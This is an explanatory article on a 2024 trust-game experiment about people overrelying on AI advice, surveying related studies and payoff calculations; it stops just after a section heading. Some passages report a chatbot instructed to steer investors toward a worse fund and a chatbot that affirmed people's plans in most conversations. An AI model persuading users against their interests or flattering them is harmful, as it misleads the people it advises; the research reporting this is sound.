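# Costly overreliance on AI advice: the trust-game experiment of Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024)

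## The experiment and the game behind it

In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) asked whether people in uncertain situations rely too much on advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, harming themselves and others. Participants played a game with one another for real money. The researchers found that merely knowing advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted the information available to them and their own assessment. This often left both the person advised and other people worse off.

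In this field, reliance is the behaviour of acting on advice. Trust is a state of mind, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to perform or behave well. Either can occur without the other. Someone may follow a navigation app out of laziness, or trust a doctor and still not take the pills. Irlenbusch (2026) notes in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, that researchers rarely observe trust directly. They usually infer it from behaviour such as taking advice or delegating a decision.

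Overreliance means following advice when the available evidence gives good reason not to. The outcome alone doesn't show whether someone relied too much on advice, because luck can make sound advice fail or poor advice succeed. The experiment was incentivized, meaning that participants' choices determined how much money they took home. Unlike in a hypothetical question, agreeing with a computer's bad advice could cost them money.

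### Aversion and appreciation

When the three researchers began, the existing experiments seemed to disagree about whether people take too little notice of algorithms or too much.

The best-known evidence of people relying too little on algorithms comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each one. Others made the forecasts themselves or did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would set their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for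 their own forecasts, yet participants who had watched it work were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The same thing happened in a task about airline passengers, where the model's errors were about half the size of people's. Watching the model err lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that varied this experience, while watching a human err lowered confidence in the human in only one.

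Algorithm aversion, the name that Dietvorst and colleagues gave to this pattern, has since come to mean giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm. Algorithm appreciation is the reverse, giving advice more weight for the same reason, and the term comes from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*. In one of their experiments 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds (the true answer was 164). Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. The measure was the share of the distance to the advice that each person moved:

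weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who began at 143 pounds and moved to 152 would score 0.45, which was the average for people who thought an algorithm had produced the number. The average was 0.30 for people who thought it came from other participants. When Logg and colleagues asked active researchers to predict the outcome of a similar experiment, the researchers expected the opposite.

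Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants turned away from the model after seeing its mistakes, but as Logg and colleagues point out, those who had not seen it perform chose it more often than the human forecaster. The comparisons also differ. When people choose between an algorithm and themselves, their confidence in their own judgement comes into play. In Logg's experiments, appreciation weakened when participants faced that choice, and also among experienced forecasters. Irlenbusch therefore treats aversion and appreciation as patterns that depend on context, not as opposing traits.

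But neither set of experiments could show people following an algorithm when they should have rejected its advice. Dietvorst's model was more accurate than the participants, so the mistake was to ignore it. The advice in Logg's weight-guessing task was almost exactly right, so participants were right to move their estimates towards it, and arguably should have moved them further. To test for overreliance, an experiment has to include some advice worth rejecting and give participants a way to recognise it.

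### Why an abstract game

*Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023) gives the fullest account of how the researchers meant to supply this. It is a conference abstract by the same three people, with two of the surnames spelled differently. They wrote it while the study was under way, so details of the published experiment may differ.

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck criticized earlier work partly because its results depended heavily on the setup. They cite a study by Hou and Jung in which changing only the descriptions of the human and algorithmic advisers could reverse which one people followed. Most experiments also used one specific task, so it is hard to know whether a finding about forecasting songs or grading applicants applies to other tasks. People bring existing beliefs to a task. For example, they are more used to computers forecasting the weather than choosing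 clothes.

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck followed a convention in behavioural economics and used a game with almost no story attached. They hoped that its results would bear on decisions such as recruiting and loan approval, in which someone must decide whether to take a chance on a stranger. The game also appealed to them because nobody can be sure what the other player will do until that player acts, just as people outside the laboratory often cannot know in advance whether advice is right.

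The game removes settings such as a recruiter's office or a bank, but it doesn't remove context entirely. Participants still have to judge a stranger's character to guess whether that person will share money. They may well have views about how good a language model is at judging people, and those views could differ from their views about its arithmetic.

### The trust game

The game comes from *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). Two players each start with $10. The first decides how much to send to the second, and the experimenters triple that amount. The second then decides how much, if anything, to send back. They play once and never learn each other's identity. This rules out reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment, the usual reasons for honouring a stranger's investment.

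If both players care only about their own money, and both know it, the second mover has no reason to return anything. The first mover expects this and sends nothing, so the players lose the chance to triple the money.

People mostly did not play this way. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a handbook entry on the experiment, 30 of the 32 first movers sent money, and the average amount sent was $5.16. Five sent all $10. Of the 28 second movers who were sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing. On average, first movers lost about 50 cents by trusting.

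That last figure matters for deciding whether to follow advice to invest. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) quotes an earlier survey by Camerer that describes a return to trust of about zero as a fairly robust finding. Investors in a trust game therefore roughly break even on average, but the outcome depends on the partner, and an investor who can tell generous partners from selfish ones can gain a good deal.

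Berg and colleagues ran a second version in which participants first read a summary of what the original 32 pairs had done. First movers sent barely more than before ($5.36 on average), but second movers returned more, and first movers now gained $1.10 on average. The summary described a group of strangers, so it could not help a first mover judge the particular person they were paired with.

A standing objection to this game is that it may not measure only trust. First movers may send money because they expect some of it back, or simply because they are generous and like the idea of a stranger receiving three times what they give up. *Reciprocal Motives* raises this objection to the original results. It matters less when researchers compare groups that differ only in the advice they receive, since generous people should be about equally common in each group if people are assigned at random.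 But the objection makes it harder to claim that a particular investor's choice was a mistake.

### The researchers' version, step by step

Klingbeil and colleagues needed a game in which advice could be plainly followed or plainly refused. As Schreck and colleagues described the design in 2023, each player's choice has only two options. The player who decides whether to hand over money is the investor here, and the other player is the responder. (The 2023 text calls the investor the "trustee" and the responder the "trustor", which is the reverse of common usage.) Participants play several rounds, and each round runs as follows:

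1. The experimenters match each investor at random with a new responder.
2. The investor either keeps the whole endowment or hands over all of it.
3. If the investor hands it over, the experimenters triple the sum.
4. The responder keeps everything or returns half.

In one round, chosen in advance by the researchers, the investor also receives advice based on the past decisions of the responder they have just met. The researchers tell some investors that the advice came from an expert. They tell others that it came from an AI, specifically a generative pre-trained transformer (the type of language model behind ChatGPT) instructed to base its recommendation on those same decisions. The source label is what participants are told about who or what produced the advice. A control group receives the same playing history but no advice, to show how people use the history on their own.

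Random rematching keeps an investor from punishing or rewarding the same partner over time. The rounds are still less isolated than Berg's game, because later partners or their advisers may see a responder's record. A responder who expects this has a selfish reason to return money, so the prediction that a self-interested responder always keeps everything no longer follows. The investor can also use past behaviour as evidence about the current partner.

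The researchers also deliberately chose to give advice only once. Investors have no experience suggesting that the adviser judges better than they do, so the researchers argued that investors should reject the advice at least when it is most counterintuitive. Investors don't see the adviser make a mistake before deciding whether to follow it, and seeing mistakes drove Dietvorst's participants away from algorithms. Heavy reliance on AI advice in this game is therefore compatible with algorithm aversion later, after a few bad recommendations.

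The published study seems to have given participants more than a label identifying the adviser. In *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a bachelor's thesis built on a simplified version of the same game, Voorter (2026) describes the 2024 experiment as using human experts and ChatGPT-generated text, with the reasoning behind ChatGPT's advice included. If so, the wording and quality of that reasoning could matter as well as the label.

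### What each choice is worth

Let E be the investor's endowment. Counting only the money that E sets in play, there are three possible outcomes:

| Investor's choice | Responder's choice | Investor gets | Responder gets | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps E | none to make | E | 0 | E |
| Invests E | returns half | 1.5E | 1.5E | 3E |
| Invests E | keeps everything | 0 | 3E | 3E |

Suppose the investor thinks the responder will return half with probability p. Investing then yields 1.5E with probability p and nothing otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1.5pE. Keeping the money yields E for certain. Investing is the better bet when

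1.5pE > E, that is, when p > 2/3.

A risk-neutral investor, one who cares only about the average amount won, should invest only if the chance that the partner returns half is above two thirds. This threshold is the same for any endowment. With an endowment of €10 and a 50% chance that the partner shares, investing yields €7.50 on average, so the investor should keep the €10.

Investing raises the pair's total from E to 3E, whatever the responder does next. An investor who follows bad advice to invest with a selfish responder loses E, while the responder gets 3E. An investor who follows bad advice to keep the money, when the responder would have shared, gives up a gain of 0.5E and deprives the responder of 1.5E. In the 2023 version of the game, then, only advice to keep the money can hurt the responder.

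The two-thirds threshold applies to an investor who is neutral toward risk and cares only about their own payoff. Risk aversion raises the threshold, to about 82% if the investor's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payoff. Generosity lowers it. An investor who values each euro the responder gets at a tenth of a euro of their own should invest once the chance of a return passes about 52%, and one who values it at more than a third of a euro should invest even if the partner is certain to keep everything. Two investors who see the same partner's record and agree on what that partner will probably do can therefore reasonably make opposite choices.

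## What counted as overreliance, and what was found

Nobody can know beforehand what a responder will do, so neither of the investor's choices is certain to be right. This makes overreliance harder to spot than in experiments where one option is plainly worse. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which strictly dominated the other, meaning it was the better choice whatever happened. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. No opinion about markets or taste for risk could justify choosing the worse fund. In the trust game, by contrast, an investor who ignores a partner's good record and keeps the money might just be cautious.

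To get round this, Schreck and colleagues proposed in 2023 to look at whether investors would follow advice that was counterintuitive.

### Judging advice without an answer key

To judge whether advice was counterintuitive, the researchers planned to compare it with the partner's record, the investor's stated intuition, and the choices of a control group that got no advice. Advice to keep the money is counterintuitive if the partner has always shared, the investor feels inclined to invest, and most people in the control group invest.

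None of these comparisons would be enough alone. The record is the same for everyone, but investors differ in caution and generosity, so it can't be used to determine what a particular investor should do. Stated intuitions reflect those differences, but they are useful only if people report them before the advice has swayed them, and the 2023 text does not specify when the researchers asked. The control group avoids that problem but shows only average behavior. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the control group invest with a partner who has a poor record, and that 50% of those advised to invest do so. The advice then accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points, and counting the whole 50% as overreliant would include many people who would have invested anyway.

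Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build a similar precaution into their definition of reliance, which counts only cases where the person and the AI disagree:

reliance = probability of choosing the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own

Overreliance means having a higher probability of following advice than a rational decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it. Each investor in the trust game gets advice only once, so researchers can estimate this probability for a group of investors but not for an individual.

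### The findings

Klingbeil and colleagues report in their abstract that the AI label causes overreliance, that this overreliance is often inefficient for the person advised, and that it often has undesired effects on third parties.

The abstract gives no sample size or effect size, so "frequently" is the only indication of how large the problem was. According to Voorter, participants followed ChatGPT's advice more often than human advice, even when the human was an expert.

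The first claim, about cause, requires comparing people who received the same advice under different labels. The claim about inefficiency requires an estimate of what investors would have earned by refusing. The claim about third parties depends on what the advice recommended, since under the 2023 rules only advice to keep the money can hurt the responder.

The conclusion that the AI label caused costly overreliance rests on five premises:

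1. The partner's record favoured one choice, and the advice recommended the other.
2. Investors recognised the conflict.
3. Investors had no good reason to think that the adviser knew better.
4. They followed the advice because they believed it came from an AI.
5. Following it made them, or someone else, worse off than refusing would have.

The comparisons with stated intuitions and with the control group bear directly on whether investors recognised the conflict. The other premises need more work.

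### How much a record shows

In a hypothetical example based on the 2023 rules, a partner has returned money three times out of three. The investor started with a uniform prior, treating every possible rate of return, from never to always, as equally likely. The investor can then estimate the chance that the partner will share by adding one imaginary return and one imaginary refusal to the record. This gives four returns in five decisions, or a 0.8 chance.

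With an endowment of E, investing is worth 1.5 × 0.8E = 1.2E on average, and keeping the money is worth E. An investor who follows advice to keep it gives up 0.2E on average. The responder loses much more, because investing would have given the responder 1.5E when sharing and 3E when not, an average of 0.8 × 1.5E + 0.2 × 3E = 1.8E.

Now suppose the partner has never returned money in three chances, and the advice is to invest. The chance of a return is 0.2, so investing is worth only 0.3E. Obeying costs the investor 0.7E on average, while the responder gains 2.7E. The same method covers the records in between:

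| Returns in three rounds | Chance of a return | Value of investing | Advice against the odds | Investor's average loss from obeying | Effect on responder | Accuracy that would justify obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.2E | keep | 0.2E | −1.8E | above 2/3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9E | invest | 0.1E | +2.1E | above 4/7 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6E | invest | 0.4E | +2.4E | above 3/4 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.3E | invest | 0.7E | +2.7E | above 8/9 |

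A record of two returns in three is awkward for the researchers' approach. Many people would probably call such a partner trustworthy and feel inclined to invest, yet a risk-neutral investor who cares only about money should narrowly prefer to keep it. Advice to keep the money would therefore be counterintuitive but correct, so going against one's intuition is not always a mistake. The two choices also differ in expected payoff by only a tenth of the endowment. Guo and colleagues make a related objection to all-or-nothing measures of reliance, which treat a near tie and a glaring error alike. But the researchers firmly expected investors to reject only the most counterintuitive advice, which in this illustration means advice that contradicts a record of three returns or none.

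An investor could still doubt a responder with a perfect record. An investor who began with a more pessimistic view of strangers, equivalent to having already seen one return and three refusals, would put the chance of a return at 4/7 after seeing three more returns, and should keep the money. Responders may also share early on to build a good reputation and then keep everything near the end. The researchers' comparison with stated intuitions helps here, because an investor with such doubts should have reported being inclined to keep the money before any advice arrived.

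### Could the AI have known better?

The last column of the table shows how accurate an adviser would have to be for its advice to outweigh the partner's record. After three returns in three, the odds that the partner will share are 4 to 1. Investing pays only when the odds are better than 2 to 1, so advice to keep the money has to cut them by more than half. For that, the adviser must be right more than twice as often as it is wrong, or more than two thirds of the time. After no returns in three, the odds are 1 to 4, so advice to invest has to multiply them by more than eight, and the adviser must be right more than eight times in nine.

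These figures depend on the adviser being equally accurate about generous and selfish partners and having information of its own, so that its errors are unrelated to the record. But the AI worked from the same decision history as the investor, and a second reading of three yes-or-no decisions adds no evidence about the partner. A language model might draw on more information about how people behave in general, which could justify a different starting estimate, but that seems unlikely to make it right eight times in nine about a stranger. If the adviser has only the record to go on, advice that clearly contradicts it is a reason to doubt the adviser.

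Participants may not have reasoned this way. Some may have assumed that an AI can find patterns they would miss, or that researchers would not bother to supply useless advice. If they believed the AI was right nine times in ten, it was sensible for them to follow it. Guo and colleagues distinguish between misjudging the AI's general accuracy and judging it correctly but failing to work out when to follow the AI. Information about accuracy addresses only the first error.

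Mistaken beliefs about AI do lead to poor judgments in other tasks. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants tried to detect lies in game-show transcripts. When they relied on a poor AI adviser without knowing how poor it was, they did worse than they would have alone, and their performance recovered once they learned its true accuracy. Their expectations of AI contributed to this overreliance. Similar mistaken beliefs could explain the trust-game result, even if no one knowingly acted against their own interests.

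Whether this still counts as overreliance depends on the standard. If the standard is the available evidence, following the AI because of an unsupported belief in its insight is still overreliance. Nothing in the game supported such a belief, though people who had found ChatGPT useful elsewhere had some experience to draw on. Irlenbusch sets a stricter standard, reserving the term for people who follow AI despite evidence that it is unreliable, biased or otherwise unfit for the job. Investors had not seen this adviser fail, so the only sign of unreliability was that its advice conflicted with the record. That conflict is a strong sign when the record is lopsided, but a weak one when the record shows two returns in three.

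The claim that people acted against their own assessment is also ambiguous. An investor who meant to invest but came to expect a betrayal after reading the advice has changed their mind. Another might keep the money while still expecting the partner to share. The 2023 text refers to Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience and Solomon Asch's on conformity, in which people went along with an authority or a group against their better judgement. Only the second investor resembles those participants. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask investors what they expect both before and after the advice.

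### Bad luck and bad decisions

Following advice can be the right decision even if it leads to a loss. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person accepts advice that turns out right and rejects advice that turns out wrong, from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person follows the AI when it can be expected to do better than they would. The paper favours the strategy-graded approach and gives the example of two identical loan applications that receive the same recommendation from an AI. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, following the AI was right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart.

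The trust game often produces such pairs. In the illustration, one in five partners with a perfect record keeps everything. In those cases, an investor who followed bad advice to keep the money would do better than one who sensibly ignored it and lost the whole endowment. So the fact that followers often lost money proves little by itself. A better test is whether investors who received the advice earned less on average than control-group investors who faced similar partners.

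The cost of following advice to keep the money is harder to measure. In the 2023 design, the responder decides only after receiving the money, so if the investor keeps it, nobody learns what the responder would have done. Researchers then have to estimate the cost from the responder's record or the behaviour of similar responders. Those estimates are reasonable evidence of inefficiency on average, but they can't show that a particular investor or responder missed out.

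### The label and the reasoning

To show that the AI label itself caused the overreliance, the experiment has to hold everything else constant. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) reports an experiment that did this. Two groups received identical advice and read that its source was 80% accurate. The only difference was whether the wording and a small icon presented the adviser as a human or a computer.

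Accounts of the trust-game experiment differ on whether only the label on the advice changed. The design that Schreck and colleagues described in 2023 suggests that it did, and the phrase "mere knowledge" in the published abstract fits that reading. But Voorter reports that ChatGPT's advice included its reasoning, and these sources do not establish whether the expert's advice did too. If only ChatGPT's advice included reasoning, some investors may have followed it because of the argument rather than the label.

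There is some evidence that explaining the advice would matter little. In a preregistered experiment, Zhang (2023, *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*) had 118 students answer multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects, then revise their answers after receiving advice from a GPT model. Adding a written justification did not significantly change how much weight they gave the advice. Nor did calling the adviser an AI chatbot instead of a human expert, so there was no evidence of a label effect here either. However, the questions had correct answers that students might recognise, and an explanation of why a stranger will betray you could affect people quite differently from an explanation of a chemistry problem.

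The word "expert" also complicates the comparison. People know roughly what a medical expert is, but they may wonder what makes someone an expert on whether strangers share money, so a preference for the AI could partly reflect doubts about the human expert. Comparing the AI group with the control group doesn't settle this, because the difference between them combines the effect of receiving advice with the effect of the AI label.

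### One piece of advice instead of fifty

The experiment avoids a common weakness of research on overreliance. Participants in such studies often make 20 to 50 decisions in a row with an AI's help, and may stop paying attention. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested whether this inflates overreliance by asking 47 people to identify the occupations of 50 people from short biographies. An AI suggested an answer each time and was wrong one time in five. Some participants did all 50 in one sitting, while others did five at a time with at least an hour between sessions. Some in each group also saw explanations of the AI's suggestions.

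Participants generally sped up and accepted more wrong suggestions over time. In three of the four groups, acceptance of wrong suggestions rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each set of five biographies. It fell slightly in the group that worked in short sessions without explanations. But splitting up the work brought no clear benefit overall, and participants complained about the number of sessions. Zhang and colleagues therefore left open whether acceptance rose because the work was tedious or because people come to trust an AI more as they use it.

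Investors in the trust game receive advice in only one round, so neither process has time to develop. Any investor who follows bad advice does so on first encountering the adviser. But each investor also provides only one yes-or-no observation, which can't distinguish a careless click from a considered decision to follow the advice.

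## Do people follow AI advice more than human advice?

In the closest retest of the trust-game experiment, Voorter gave 71 people 32 recommendations each, telling them that half came from ChatGPT and half from other participants. Participants followed both about equally often. This appears to contradict the finding that an AI label makes people rely too much on advice, but the retest differs from the original in important ways. Some other experiments have found AI advice more influential than human advice, some equally influential, and some less influential.

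### The closest retest

In each round, Voorter's participants saw three past decisions by a partner, then a recommendation, and then chose whether to keep €10 or invest it. Investing turned the €10 into €40, which the partner would either keep or split equally. A seven-second countdown in half the rounds had no measurable effect.

Participants followed ChatGPT's advice 59% of the time and the human advice 58% of the time (p = .551). Voorter reports an odds ratio of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.18), where 1 would mean no difference. The odds ratio appears to be for rejecting advice, because the averages reported with it are about 41%, close to the share of recommendations that participants rejected. If so, the interval is consistent with the ChatGPT label lowering the rate of following advice by up to about four percentage points or raising it by up to about seven.

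The study had fewer than the minimum of 104 participants set by its power analysis, but the interval still excludes the effect it was designed to detect, an odds ratio of 1.5. The measure of reliance is a bigger problem. Voorter counted every choice that matched the advice, including choices people would have made anyway because the partner's record suggested the same choice. This would dilute any effect confined to counterintuitive advice. Suppose a quarter of the recommendations were counterintuitive, and the ChatGPT label made people 12 percentage points more likely to follow those. The overall rate would rise by only three points, which is well within the interval.

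The advisers were different too. The human advisers were supposedly fellow participants, not experts, and both sources gave recommendations without the reasoning that ChatGPT reportedly gave in the original. The instructions described ChatGPT as trained on data from previous participants, which should have helped the AI by giving people a reason to think it knew more than another student did.

Participants also had little at stake. Most were psychology students who took part for course credit, and neither the information letter nor the instructions promised a payout from the game. They had no live partner and never learned how their choices turned out.

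The payoffs also changed, with the investment quadrupling instead of tripling. A risk-neutral investor should therefore invest when the chance of sharing is above one half, compared with two thirds in the 2023 design. Under the uniform prior used earlier, investing €10 with a partner who has shared twice in three rounds now returns €12 on average (0.6 × €20), so it is worth the risk. Refusing to invest with a partner who has always shared costs €6 on average, three times as much as under the 2023 rules with the same €10. Bad advice should therefore have been easier to spot and more expensive to follow, although the money was hypothetical.

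### Changing only the label

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, ran a much larger experiment that separated the effect of the label from the effect of the text. Their 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. One in ten received a payout that depended on the report, from 50p for a one to £3 for a six. Nobody could check the reports, so participants could lie to increase their potential payout.

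Before reporting, most participants read advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Earlier participants had written some of the advice, and GPT-J, an early open-source language model, had generated the rest after training on the human-written examples. Some readers learned whether a person or GPT-J had written their advice, while others learned only that the two were equally likely.

If everyone were honest, the average report would be 3.5. People who got no advice reported 3.99 on average. When the source was hidden, dishonest advice raised the average to 4.60 if the AI had written it and 4.59 if a person had. Revealing the source made no significant difference, and people who knew that their dishonest advice came from an AI reported an average of 4.62. Honest advice had no significant effect, whether it came from the AI or a person. Participants who hadn't been told the source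 were right half the time when Leib and colleagues asked them to guess it.

This is good evidence that an AI label doesn't always matter. But the dishonest advice encouraged people to do something that earned them money. Someone looking for an excuse to lie may not care whether it comes from an AI or a person, whereas an investor who follows counterintuitive advice acts against their own inclination. The human advisers were also peers, so the experiment didn't test how people weigh an AI's advice against an expert's.

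### When an AI makes the argument

The clearest case of AI advice having more influence than human advice comes from Greubel and colleagues, whose investors chatted with an adviser before choosing between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. Someone investing 50 units at a time should choose the first, because (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7. Someone investing 100 units at a time should choose the second, which leaves 91.2 units instead of 89.2. Market movements multiply both figures equally, so they don't change which fund is better.

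A random draw determined which fund each adviser promoted. The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, had instructions to promote it, and the human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose it. Investors were playing for real money too. Of those who got no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The table gives the share who did so with each kind of adviser:

| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
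|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutrally presented | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the bank's chatbot and the lay advisers, because in both cases investors knew that another participant might profit from their choice. The chatbot had more influence than the lay advisers, by 9.9 points when it promoted the better fund and 13.6 points when it promoted the worse one.

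Even investors who usually chose well on their own were vulnerable to bad advice. Among those who put in at least 67 units at a time, 88% of those without advice chose the better fund, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Some of the unadvised investors may have been right for a poor reason, since picking the lower management fee gives the correct answer at those amounts, but the chatbot still led many people away from the better fund.

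The chatbot and the human advisers wrote different messages, so the AI label alone doesn't explain the AI's greater influence. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the persuasiveness of each conversation from 1 to 9 without being told who the adviser was. The AI's advice averaged 6.22 and the humans' 4.73. Adjusting for this score reduced the gap in influence between AI and human advisers from 12.2 points to 2.2, but also adjusting for features of the language left a gap of 6.3 points. The ratings may be biased towards the chatbot, since the same model produced both the advice and the scores. Irlenbusch cites evidence that language models may favour résumés written in a style like their own. Still, better arguments plausibly explain much of the AI's advantage.

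### Does the human's expertise explain the difference?

The professional advisers in Greubel's experiment swayed investors almost as much as the chatbots did. When the adviser promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors with a professional adviser still chose the better one, compared with 34.8% in the two chatbot groups combined. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 200 investors in total had a professional adviser, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

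The human advisers' apparent expertise doesn't explain why the two trust-game experiments got different results. Voorter suggests that the retest may have found no AI advantage because its human advisers seemed less expert than the original ones, but that should have made ChatGPT look better by comparison. Voorter also cites a 2019 experiment by Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn in which people favoured whichever adviser seemed more expert, and preferred the human when both seemed expert. On that pattern, people should have followed ChatGPT more than the fellow students in the retest and less than the expert in the original, but neither experiment found this.

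Greubel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Merkle that gives the original result some support. In that study, people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. An explanation based on the content of the advice fits the two trust-game experiments better than one based on expertise, because the retest removed the reasoning that may have made ChatGPT's advice convincing. But the retest also removed the money and the live partner, so it can't show which change mattered.

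### Trusting an adviser without following it

People can think highly of an AI's advice and still act no differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. If they won, the researchers would carry out their decision. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

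Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about nine tenths of a standard deviation on each measure. Yet the amounts they gave did not differ significantly between groups. Participants gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 without advice. For the two kinds of adviser, the data were about five times as likely if giving did not differ as if it did, which is moderate evidence of no difference. For the chatbot compared with no advice, the ratio was only 2.4, so the chatbot could still have reduced giving slightly.

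The advice itself helps to explain the result. When advisers suggested an amount, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. The chatbot also affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It adapted to the person it was advising, whereas the same model gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times when the researchers asked it to make the decision outside any conversation with a participant.

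The adviser in the donation experiment mostly endorsed people's plans, so they had little chance to over-rely on it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people respond to an AI that disagrees with them. It does suggest that trust ratings are a poor guide to how much people rely on advice.

Only 64% of the people who talked to a human adviser believed that they had, even though Maier and colleagues had promised not to deceive anyone. The donation results were the same when the researchers looked only at conversations in which participants believed what they had been told about their adviser. But as chatbots become common, researchers may find it harder to convince participants that a human adviser is human.

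### When human advice does more

Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, found the reverse of the original result in games about cooperation. One of these games, the stag hunt, resembles the trust game because the decision depends on guessing what a stranger will do. According to Babin and Chauhan's 2024 appendix, each player can take a safe 50 cents or try to cooperate, which pays a dollar if the other player also cooperates and nothing otherwise. Cooperating pays more on average only if the other player is more likely than not to cooperate.

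Advice from either source made people more cooperative, but human advice was associated with more cooperation than AI advice. With human advice, the probability of choosing to cooperate in the stag hunt rose by 14%. Contributions rose by 19% in a game where players pay into a common fund, and by 8% in one where a player decides how much to give away. Players also preferred human advice and were more willing to pay for it.

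These results don't necessarily mean that people ignored the AI. Babin and Chauhan found that human advisers appealed more to social norms, while the AI's advice dealt more with risk and strategy. Someone who reads a warning about risk and then takes the safe 50 cents has followed the advice, but in this experiment that counts as less cooperation. The choice of adviser could also have affected the results, because the appendix shows that in at least one version players chose between a human and a chatbot, and those who chose the human may have been more cooperative to begin with.

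*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence of people neglecting useful AI advice. In one part of the experiment, 88 people played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against human opponents, and some rounds counted towards their pay. In each round they made a provisional choice, saw an algorithm's recommendation, and then decided whether to switch. The algorithm looked for patterns in the opponent's play, and it had beaten about 60% of participants when they played against it.

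When the algorithm disagreed with them, participants stuck with their own choice 50.2% of the time. Always following it would have raised their chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and cut their chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. At €2 for a win and €1 for a draw, this was worth about nine cents more per paid round, a small advantage that was hard to notice while playing. Participants rejected the next recommendation 21% of the time after following the advice and winning, and 33% of the time after following it and losing.

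Gill and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so the players may have been reluctant to take advice from anyone. Irlenbusch cites work by Ivanova-Stenzel in which people underused human and AI agents that demonstrably outperformed them, perhaps because they didn't want to give up control.

### When an AI seems likely to know better

The results are so mixed that an average across studies is of limited use. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. It also found that this aversion depended strongly on context and was often an artefact of how researchers studied it.

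A second meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* by Xin Qin and colleagues, which MIT Sloan summarises, examined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. It found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't call for a personal approach. Choosing a fund by comparing fees fits both conditions, while deciding how much to give to charity is more personal. It is less clear whether the trust game fits them, because an investor could see the task as finding a pattern in three past decisions or as judging someone's character.

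This fits Irlenbusch's view that reliance on AI depends on context. Irlenbusch also argues that telling people where advice came from isn't enough to make them rely on it appropriately, because they can't judge its quality from the source alone. It would be more useful to tell them how well the AI performs compared with a person.

Investors' trust in AI is also less surprising in the fund experiment than in the trust game. When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to identify the better fund without promoting either, it was right 99% of the time. Investors who trusted a chatbot to compare fees were relying on it for a task it usually does well, and they were misled because someone had told it to mislead them. The AI had no such advantage in the trust game, so investors who deferred to it there may have been carrying over a habit from tasks in which AI does give better advice.

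## Do money, warnings and AI literacy reduce overreliance?

Klingbeil and colleagues paid participants according to their choices, so their experiment shows that people over-rely on AI advice even when it can cost them money. It can't show whether the money made them more careful, because everyone had the same incentive. To find out, researchers would have to compare participants who are paid for good decisions with participants who aren't.

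Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, did this with questions about films. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. Some people had access to AI advice, while others worked alone.

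### Advice that was almost always wrong

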